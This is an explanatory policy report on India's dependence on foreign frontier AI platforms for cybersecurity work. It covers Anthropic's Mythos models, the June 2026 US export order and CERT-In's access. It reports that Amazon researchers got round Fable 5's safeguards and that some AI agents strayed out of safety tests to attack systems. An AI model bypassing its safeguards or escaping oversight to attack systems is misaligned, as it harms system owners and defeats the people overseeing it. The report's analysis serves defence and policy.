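# National capacity for frontier AI security research and dependence on foreign AI platforms: the case of India

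## The technology, the institutions and the question for India

Frontier AI security research uses the most capable artificial intelligence models to find and fix flaws in software, or tests and secures the models themselves. Governments took a sharp interest in it in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the model from general release largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting such flaws. Most models of this class belong to a few American companies, which decide who may use them. India began asking for access to Mythos in April. By early November its national cyber agency had access and was running small, controlled experiments, as The Indian Express reported in *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. The question for India is how much of this work it must be able to do itself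 and how much it can safely rely on foreign AI platforms for.

A model here is a very large set of numerical parameters, or weights, which a developer sets by training on text and code. "Frontier" is a relative term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a frontier model in April may be ordinary by December.

### The two halves of the research

One half of the field applies AI models to software, such as an operating system, a web browser or the code behind a bank's payments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model and its tests, distinguishes defensive use (finding and fixing vulnerabilities) from offensive use (designing ways to exploit them). Both begin with the same discovery and differ in purpose. A developer also cannot easily train a model for one without the other. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity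 capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to exploit software. The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching.

The other half tests the model itself. Researchers measure what it can do, try to get round its safeguards, and look for ways an outsider could tamper with it or steal it. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, for instance, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) studied the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack, which had worried them most in Mythos Preview. On the protective side, CERT-In (the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team) lists prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads), poisoned training data and model theft, according to Digital Terminal's *CERT-In Mandates 12-Hour Fix Window as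 AI-Powered Cyber Threats Escalate*.

These two kinds of work require different access. Securing software takes a working account, the source code and engineers who can judge the results, while testing a model requires seeing what it can do without its safeguards. Ordinary customers get only the finished product, but according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company lets outside evaluators test versions with and without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

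### From flaw to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Security researchers call it a zero-day while the software's maker does not know of it or has not patched it, and an N-day once it is known but many users have yet to install the patch. Ideally, someone finds the flaw, someone confirms that it is real and serious, the maker writes a patch, and everyone who runs the software installs it. An attacker can use the flaw at any point before the patch is installed.

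AI models now do much of the work of finding software vulnerabilities. In the procedure that Carlini and colleagues describe, researchers give a model an isolated copy of a program and ask it to look for a vulnerability. The model ranks the program's files by how likely each is to contain one. Many copies of the model then examine the highest-ranked files in parallel, running the program to test for possible vulnerabilities and reporting those they confirm. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings.

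Another copy of the model first checks the reports and drops those that are true but trivial. Security contractors hired by Anthropic then checked reports before they went to the software's maintainers. Across 198 reports, the contractors' severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and was within one level of it in 98%. That is a good record, but the flaws the team describes are mostly memory errors, which existing tools can verify automatically. No such check exists for a mistake in a bank's rules for approving transfers, so it would be rash to assume the same level of agreement there.

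Patching is the bottleneck. At the time of the April announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Manual checking was part of the reason, since it spared maintainers a flood of reports but slowed the whole process. Patching is no quicker inside an organisation. Outlook Business gives the example of a bank whose model flags a flaw in its payments code. Engineers still have to check whether the flaw is real, which systems it affects and whether payments will keep running after the fix.

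Installing the patch is the step AI seems to have changed least. Rishi Bal, chief executive of BharatGen, a government-backed Indian developer of AI models, gives the example of an internet-connected refrigerator. Its maker has little incentive to issue updates years after the sale, and its owner may not know how to install them.

Attackers take an average of 44 days to exploit a newly found vulnerability, down from 745 five years earlier, according to the Data Security Council of India and Boston Consulting Group. Models like Mythos are only months old, so they probably didn't cause most of that fall, but they may well shorten the time further. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (15 April 2026) warns that such models can reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours.

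AI speeds up finding flaws, running first checks on them and exploiting them, but it helps much less with the slow work that people must do afterwards. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, though they concede that attackers could gain first if developers release flaw-finding models carelessly. Bal also expects attackers to have the advantage in the near term, because defenders have so many systems to look after. Even the best flaw-finding model helps a country only to the extent that someone installs the patches.

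### What Anthropic reported, and the names of its models

Anthropic itself made the April claims about Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme of restricted access for defensive work, reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD was 27 years old, and another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old.

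Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

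Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Anthropic had to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, but it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of them so that anyone can later confirm what it held in April. The severity ratings are the least certain part, because for most of the thousands of flaws they rest on the model's own grading and an extrapolation from those 198 reports. The British government's AI Security Institute published its own tests within a week, and these provide stronger evidence. Anthropic was probably not the only company with such a model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, reported that OpenAI was finishing something similar for a small set of companies.

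Press reports often write "Mythos" for any of three models, and confuse them with their siblings for the general public.

| Date in 2026 | For general use | For vetted users only |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Claude Mythos Preview |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic said at the June launch that separate AI systems, called classifiers, screen requests to Fable 5 and redirect those about cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Mythos 5 answers such requests itself. Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month and later restored it.

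The 5.1 versions made more security work possible without vetting. Fable 5.1 will search source code for vulnerabilities for any customer, and Claude Security, a code-scanning product that Anthropic sells to its enterprise customers, runs on Mythos 5.1. By September, a company with an ordinary contract could buy a good part of the vulnerability-finding step. The work that still required vetting was mostly closer to attack, though defenders also need it to prove that a flaw is dangerous. On 6 October, Anthropic opened three tiers of vetted access and said that existing Glasswing members would move into one of them.

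### Who does what in India

Three bodies share the main work of cyber defence in India. *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a policy brief from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, describes them. CERT-In, part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), is the national hub for incidents. It receives reports of breaches, issues advisories, coordinates responses and conducts audits. By the government's count, it handled 29.44 lakh (2.944 million) incidents in 2025.

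The National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) protects the systems whose loss would most harm the country, in power, banking, telecom, transport, health and government. It is part of a different parent body, the National Technical Research Organisation, and ultimately reports to the Prime Minister's Office. The National Security Council Secretariat coordinates all the agencies, and its National Cyber Security Coordinator links them and can bring them together but has no authority to give them orders.

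If a serious flaw turned up in software that both a power company and a small exporter run, NCIIPC would be responsible for the power company and CERT-In for the exporter. The two agencies have separate chains of command, and the Coordinator, the one official whose job spans both, can command neither. Researchers at the Takshashila Institution thought that all three bodies had limited powers and capacities even before Mythos. They proposed a frontier AI task force in the Coordinator's office, with members from industry and research because the government lacks enough expertise of its own. The task force would send the Coordinator recommendations but issue no directives. That would keep it small and quick to set up, but the Coordinator would still have no authority over either agency.

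MeitY also supports Indian AI development. Under the IndiaAI Mission, the central government's AI programme, 12 organisations and consortia, including BharatGen and the company Sarvam AI, are developing foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can build on. The ministry therefore houses CERT-In, which needs models that can find software flaws, and backs the firms that might one day supply them. These roles already overlapped by July, when MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said that CERT-In was using a mix of open-source and Indian models to examine code while the government sought access to Mythos.

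### CERT-In's advisory on frontier AI

CERT-In issued its advisory on 26 April 2026, nineteen days after the Mythos announcement. CyberPeace's *Frontier AI and Cyber Risk* gives its title as "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks" and its number as CIAD-2026-0020. CERT-In rated it high severity and, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI Risk Defence*, addressed it to organisations, small firms and individuals.

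According to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*, CERT-In warned that frontier models can find vulnerabilities, generate exploits, scout targets and run multi-stage attacks with minimal human intervention. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the agency's concern that the "dual-use nature" of models from Anthropic and OpenAI could "lower the barrier to entry for malicious cyber actors". The agency's main advice is that organisations should treat every newly disclosed critical flaw in widely used software as one that attackers could exploit "within hours, not weeks". National Herald's *AI is reshaping cyber warfare. Is India ready?* also highlights its recommendation that organisations expose fewer services to the internet.

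Most of this is ordinary security practice at a faster pace, and later events suggest that CERT-In was right to start there. On 15 October it warned of AI agents that had attacked systems. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) explains that some had strayed out of AI companies' safety tests and criminals were running others, but both kinds got in through old, well-known gaps. Defenders can close these gaps without Mythos.

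The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) noted that the advisory lacks the statutory force of CERT-In's April 2022 directions, although regulators increasingly treat high-severity advisories as benchmarks for compliance. On 25 May, CERT-In issued a longer blueprint containing deadlines for fixing flaws according to their severity, which JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026) summarises. Digital Terminal referred to a 12-hour "mandate" in its headline, but reported the deadlines as recommendations.

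### Four things a country can do with a model

What a country can do with a model depends first on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its owner's servers or a cloud company's, and customers reach it over the internet. Mythos is hosted, whether customers use it through Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The customer's code goes to the server, and the owner can close the account. Since June, Anthropic has also kept all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to watch for misuse. CERT-In has confined its experiments to small datasets because it does not want to expose sensitive government data to a system it hardly controls.

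The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model in their own data centre and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back. A bank can use such a model on its source code without sending the code to anyone outside. But researchers at the Takshashila Institution point out that attackers can also use a capable open-weight model without safeguards.

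At a minimum, a country can use a model by giving it code to examine and acting on the results. This requires access to the model and engineers who can tell real flaws from false alarms, and CERT-In now does it with Mythos on a small scale. A country may also be able to test a model, which means measuring its abilities and safeguards without relying on the developer's claims. It may adapt a model for its own purposes, for example by training it further on the kind of code that Indian banks run. Deep changes of this sort normally require the model's weights. A country may also train a model from scratch, as BharatGen did with Param 2, a 17-billion-parameter model that handles English and 22 Indian languages.

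Using, testing, adapting and training models form a rough ladder, along which cost and skill tend to rise. Control and quality do not rise together. Mythos is among the strongest tools CERT-In could have, but Anthropic can withdraw it. Indian models are unlikely to match Mythos at first, though no foreign company can withdraw Param 2. A country need not take these steps in order, since CERT-In was working with Indian models months before it had Mythos. Testing is useful at every step, because a country that cannot measure models cannot tell whether a substitute is good enough.

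## What dependence on a foreign AI platform is

A country depends on a foreign AI platform when someone outside the country can withdraw the platform or make it worse, no replacement would be ready in time, and the loss would do real harm. These conditions can all hold for one task but not another, so a country can depend on a model for checking bank software and use the same model for translation without depending on it.

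How quickly users need to replace an AI platform depends on their work. An office that drafts letters with a model can wait weeks for a new supplier, but a team checking whether a newly disclosed flaw affects the power grid can't, because CERT-In now tells organisations to expect attacks within hours. Security teams therefore become dependent on a platform sooner than most other users of AI.

Technological sovereignty, the opposite of dependence, is the ability to keep a function running and control how it is used, regardless of what outside suppliers decide. It does not require making everything at home, because a tested fallback or a second supplier in another country may be enough. Analysts who spoke to Business Today after the June shutdown similarly thought complete independence was neither realistic nor desirable for India. They wanted the country to reduce dependence where the risks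 were highest and alternatives were feasible.

### Trade, mutual dependence and chokepoints

Most imports fall outside this definition. If a foreign laptop maker stops selling to Indian offices, they can switch to another brand with little harm.

Mutual dependence is a harder case, because a cut-off would hurt both sides. India is Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, according to industry estimates in Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, so Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to keep serving Indian customers. But the American government made the decision in June, and it does not depend on Anthropic's revenue, so India's importance as a customer gives it much less leverage over the government than over the company.

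The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this problem in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can turn it against others. This challenged an older view in international relations that trade restrains governments because each side loses if it breaks the tie. The state can watch what passes through the hub, which they called the panopticon effect, or shut others out, the chokepoint effect. Their main example was SWIFT, the Belgium-based system that carries payment messages between banks. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under American and European pressure. To use a hub this way, a state needs jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions able to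 give the order.

Hosted frontier models fit this account fairly well. A few companies run them, most of those companies are subject to American law, and each can see its customers' requests and close their accounts. The fit is weaker because these models lack the network effect that makes SWIFT hard to replace. A bank needs to be on the network that other banks use, but a model finds the same flaws in a program however many other people use it. A rival model therefore needs only to be good enough, so an AI chokepoint probably lasts only until rivals catch up.

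### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required it to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

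Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted organisations named in an annex to a second letter from the controls on Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Financial Express' *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for ‘trusted partners’* reported that the list included more than 100 companies and institutions and that the government had not published it. On 30 June, 18 days after the original order, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

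| From | Did Anthropic need a US licence to serve foreigners? | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | No | General public | A small vetted group |
| 12 June | Yes, for both models | None | None |
| 26 June | Yes, except for Mythos 5 at listed organisations | None | Over 100 approved US organisations |
| 30 June | No | General public, from 1 July | Approved US organisations |

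### How a government can "export-control" a chatbot

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides what American companies may export under the Export Administration Regulations. It normally restricts exports by writing a public rule or adding an item to a public list. It can also privately tell one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for some kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular customers in China. It had never used one to keep a product from every foreigner.

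The order covered people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to citizens or lawful permanent residents. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad. The order also covered an Indian engineer in California without permanent residency, and her internet traffic would not have shown her nationality.

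Lawyers disagree about whether export controls apply to the use of a hosted model. A customer sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call that a release of technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department held that remote access alone was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

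There are two replies on the government's side. The first is that a rival could use distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. If that works well enough, access does give away some of the technology. The second is that some of the model's answers may themselves count as technology. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, observed that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and that some answers about cyberattacks could arguably meet that definition. He thought the legal framework at least plausible, but he was writing before the letter became public. The letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs, which weakens the second reply.

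An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The suit restored nobody's access during those 18 days, and a foreign government planning its cyber defence should not count on an American court to act faster next time.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick said the reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Since Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, officials feared that anyone who knew the method could use Mythos 5's abilities. David Sacks, formerly the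 White House's lead official on AI, said that the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon technique led the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws when the company tested them. Every model it tried, including small and old ones, could write the demonstration code. If that is right, then at least for this technique, the order denied Chinese intelligence only what a Chinese company already offered. Anthropic, which had received only verbal evidence, accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

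Anthropic has the better case on the specific incident, although it was judging its own product with a great deal of money at stake. Outsiders can repeat its comparison on publicly available models, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government did not publish its evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

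The wider worry is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. A government that takes this seriously may well step in again. On 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for a new order and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. It also gave Anthropic's customers no protection.

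### The licence ended before India could get Mythos 5

Indian reports in July described American export restrictions on Mythos 5 as still in force. Financial Express wrote that the US government had lifted restrictions on Fable 5 but kept those on Mythos 5. NDTV Profit's *Looking At Sandbox AI Model With 60-70% of Mythos Capabilities* reported that Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said on 13 July that export controls were limiting access to some systems.

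Lutnick's letter contradicts this. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes it as ending the licence requirement for exports "of the Mythos or Fable models". Reuters also saw the letter and reported that the controls had been lifted. So from 30 June, no export order stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to an Indian agency.

Only an agreement about release remained. Anthropic announced the same day that it had restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations and was still working with the government to expand access to other partners, including international ones. India could not yet use the model, as the Indian reports had said, but the reason they gave was wrong.

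The difference affects how India could respond. A company that needs an export licence can apply for one and receive a decision, but there is no such process for an understanding between a company and its government, and an outsider can't easily tell which of the two is delaying access. India had to persuade both Anthropic and the American government. CERT-In later got access to Mythos, but Anthropic has not published the details of the arrangement, as Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) notes. It is therefore unclear how far the access still depends on American approval.

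Krishnan had already raised the danger of abrupt cut-offs with American officials in June. By his account in The New Indian Express' *US assures India of stable AI technology access after Anthropic model suspension*, they told him that access would not be an issue for trusted partners. Their assurance probably makes another cut-off less likely. But it was oral and is known only from his account, and in his letters, Lutnick kept the power to change the terms.

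### Did the shutdown reveal dependence?

The episode showed that an outside party can withdraw a frontier model from India within hours. It is much weaker evidence about the other two conditions.

For ordinary office work and programming, the shutdown of Fable 5 was only an inconvenience. Customers had used the model for three days, so few can have built anything important on it. Replacements were also available. Hours before the order, Anthropic had announced that Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, would give Claude to 50,000 employees. Mint's *Do Anthropic’s US strictures put India on the back foot?* reported that the company could keep using the earlier models, which had been the best Anthropic offered for general use until that week.

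Defensive security work probably suffered more. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. But the order applied only to the two new models, not to the older Mythos Preview. The harm would have been far greater if the order had come a year later, after banks and agencies had arranged their patching around Mythos 5.

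A replacement platform must also be beyond the control of whoever cut off access to the first one. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners approved by the American government. The government had requested this without issuing an order. An Indian agency with accounts at both companies is protected if one of them fails or raises its prices, but the American government can still cut off its access to both.

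Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch", according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The legal scholar Christakis (2026) objects in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not aimed at Europe or any other ally and may have reflected a real security concern. He is probably right about the intention, since Americans lost access as well. But a country can be dependent on a supplier that isn't hostile, just as a hospital needs a generator even if the grid operator cuts its power by mistake.

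### Nayara Energy and Microsoft

India had faced a different form of the problem a year earlier. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries, at Vadinar in Gujarat. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara as part of its measures against Russia. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, including Outlook email and Teams messaging.

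No Indian law required this, and the United States, where Microsoft is based, had not sanctioned Nayara. The Indian refiner said that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of the European rules, and had also locked the company out of its own data even though its licences were fully paid. A country that considers only its relations with the supplier's home government would have missed this risk, because multinational suppliers obey several governments and tend to be cautious when they are unsure.

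Nayara moved its email to the Indian provider Rediff within days and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft said it was in talks with the European Union about keeping the service going. It restored the service on 30 July, before the court had ruled on whether the suspension was lawful. It is unclear whether the lawsuit or the talks had more influence on that decision.

By the definition above, Nayara was not very dependent on Microsoft for sending email, since a substitute was running within days. It did depend on Microsoft for its stored messages and files, because no other provider could supply them. Nayara could take Microsoft to an Indian court, but an Indian user of Fable 5 had no comparable way to challenge Lutnick's letter, since Anthropic was obeying an order from its own government.

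### Four channels of dependence

Dependence on a foreign AI platform can harm a country in other ways besides a cut-off. This section treats four channels separately because the time needed to replace what is lost differs so much between them. Imported chips are another channel, with different problems. The times below are rough, since nobody has measured most of them for Indian agencies.

**Access to the model.** A programmer who uses a model through a chat window can change to another in minutes. Replacing a model that software calls automatically takes longer, because a company must first find all the software that calls it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers in June to search their internal tools, automated agents and code-management systems for hidden calls to the suspended models. It also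 warned that a substitute might need its own review against data rules and promises to customers. For an ordinary company, the change probably takes days or weeks. A regulated company should expect months, since, according to Financial Express, changing models can require fresh performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. These estimates assume that an equally good model exists. For the hardest work that Mythos does, a customer cut off by the US government may have to wait until a developer elsewhere catches up.

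**Cloud hosting.** An agency may run its own software, or even its own open-weight model, on servers rented from a foreign company. If it loses the servers, everything on them stops, whoever made the model. The EU's Data Act gives a rough guide to how long a move takes. A provider can require up to two months' notice, and then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if a quicker move is technically unfeasible. Those limits are based on the provider cooperating, but Nayara's lockout shows that a suspended customer may be unable to retrieve the data it needs to begin the move. Keeping a current copy of the data elsewhere shortens the move considerably and costs little compared with a second data centre.

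An organisation that uses a hosted model to look for weaknesses in its code gives the model's owner both the code and a list of the weaknesses found. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, and it occurs even when the service works perfectly. Anthropic keeps traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days and has promised to tell the American government about malicious activity. The promise doesn't cover ordinary defensive work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has passed on an Indian customer's code, but India has no way to check.

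An agency can stop sending code to a foreign AI platform within hours, but it can't take back the code it has already sent. Engineers can change exposed passwords in about a day, but a flaw that the supplier knows about remains useful to an attacker until every affected system is patched, which may take months or years. Switching to another model doesn't undo this exposure, so deciding what to send matters more for this risk than any fallback plan.

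The owner of a hosted model can change it at any time without telling customers, who may notice only that the results have become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) documented an early case. Between March and June 2023, the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the fall came from extra formatting marks around the code. A person could easily delete these marks, but they would have broken software that fed the answers straight into another program.

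Anthropic made a similar change to Fable 5 when it brought the model back, but did so openly. It added a stricter classifier to block the technique Amazon had found. The classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 notifies users when it hands a request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Customers could not decline the change, which came out of a negotiation between an American company and the American government. When Fable 5 returned in July, it was somewhat less useful to someone debugging a payments system in Mumbai than it had been before its withdrawal in June.

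Replacing a model that has become worse takes longer than replacing one that has disappeared, because the agency using it must first notice the decline. An agency that tests the model every week on a fixed set of programs with known flaws could spot a large drop in performance within days. Without such tests, it might assume for months that software has no flaws because the model no longer finds them.

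## Negotiated access: India and Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, India had no comparable model and could not buy a subscription. It had to ask for access from both Anthropic, which was choosing customers one by one, and the US government. More than six months passed before CERT-In had a working account.

### Who gets into Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of restricted access for defensive work, began in April with roughly 50 organisations. Researchers at the Takshashila Institution called the group "entirely American". The twelve names in the launch announcement, listed in Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), fit that description. They include Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and Anthropic itself. But Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* reports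 that some British organisations also had early access.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Anthropic declined to name the new partners, but a spokesperson said they included government organisations, according to CP24's *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four fold to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026).

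Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of countries that the Financial Times got from a person familiar with the matter: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, eight European countries and India. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also joined.

Anthropic's test suits companies that maintain widely used software. It does not fit a national agency like CERT-In well, because most of the software the agency is concerned with belongs to other organizations. Even with an account, CERT-In needs a bank or ministry to provide the code.

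### Price and privacy

Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word. If a line of code is about ten tokens, having the model read a million lines once costs about $250. A proper search would cost much more, because the model reads the code many times and produces a lot of output. Even so, cost is unlikely to hold back a national agency.

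Privacy is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic keeps traffic on its Mythos-class models for at least 30 days, and it can keep prompts and answers longer for a safety investigation or if the law requires it. Customers who reach the models through another company's cloud get no exemption. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company said that it never trains on business customers' data without explicit permission, and explained that it can detect misuse only by comparing activity over time and across accounts. The explanation is credible, since a single request to find a flaw looks much the same from an attacker as from a defender. But the policy leaves the customers with the most sensitive code unable to buy the privacy they want.

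Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic began to back away from the policy in September after businesses complained. The planned alternative lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. Anthropic's *Covered models* mentions only a phased start to this option in autumn 2026, so CERT-In may well have begun its tests under the older terms.

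### India's bid from April to June

By 17 April, the payments firms One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs were pressing Anthropic to let them test their own systems with Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). NASSCOM, the Indian IT industry's trade body, asked Anthropic to include Indian technology firms in Glasswing. The case for including them was reasonable, because businesses worldwide run software that Indian companies wrote.

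The government's first response was defensive. In April, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman and IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw met the banks to discuss the danger Mythos posed to them. Sitharaman told the Indian Banks' Association to set up a joint system for responding to threats and told the banks to hire the best security specialists available, The Indian Express reported.

By the end of the month the government was also seeking access to the model itself. Indian officials were talking to the American government and, separately, to Anthropic at its headquarters, according to Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic's Mythos Despite Security Concerns* reported that Sitharaman said the IT ministry was also in touch with companies already testing Mythos.

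In May officials went further and asked Anthropic to host its Claude models inside India, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Local hosting would have kept Indian data in the country and put the servers under the jurisdiction of Indian courts. It would not have protected India from a cut-off, because Anthropic would still have controlled the models and the American government could still have ordered the company to switch them off.

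Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported in late May that the large IT companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their own software for weaknesses that Mythos could expose. Infosys was also preparing patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software.

The June expansion gave India part of what it wanted. According to Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), officials said on 3 June that fewer than ten Indian organisations in cybersecurity, telecom, banking and finance had received access. The big IT services companies were not among them. The government had already said it would not represent private firms and would press only for national concerns and critical infrastructure. It had asked specifically for CERT-In to be admitted.

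Reports that month, including SuperKalam's *Key cybersecurity agencies set to get access to Anthropic's Mythos*, named four Indian government bodies that were about to get Mythos: CERT-In, NCIIPC, the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre and the telecom department's Digital Intelligence Platform. In November officials confirmed access only for CERT-In. If NCIIPC, the agency responsible for power grids and banks, is still waiting for access, it has to go through CERT-In to use the model.

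### Waiting from June to November

The American export order of 12 June lasted only 18 days, so it can't explain the whole delay. On 3 July, after the order had ended, IT secretary Krishnan told an industry conference that India was still talking to American officials about joining Glasswing. He said India would not wait for the outcome, since existing models could do 60–70% of the testing.

On 13 July he said that India was still negotiating with both Washington and Anthropic, the news agency IANS reported in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). The talks may have taken this long because Anthropic's security checks took months, the American government was slow to agree informally, or India hesitated over what it was willing to send. It is unclear which of these mattered most.

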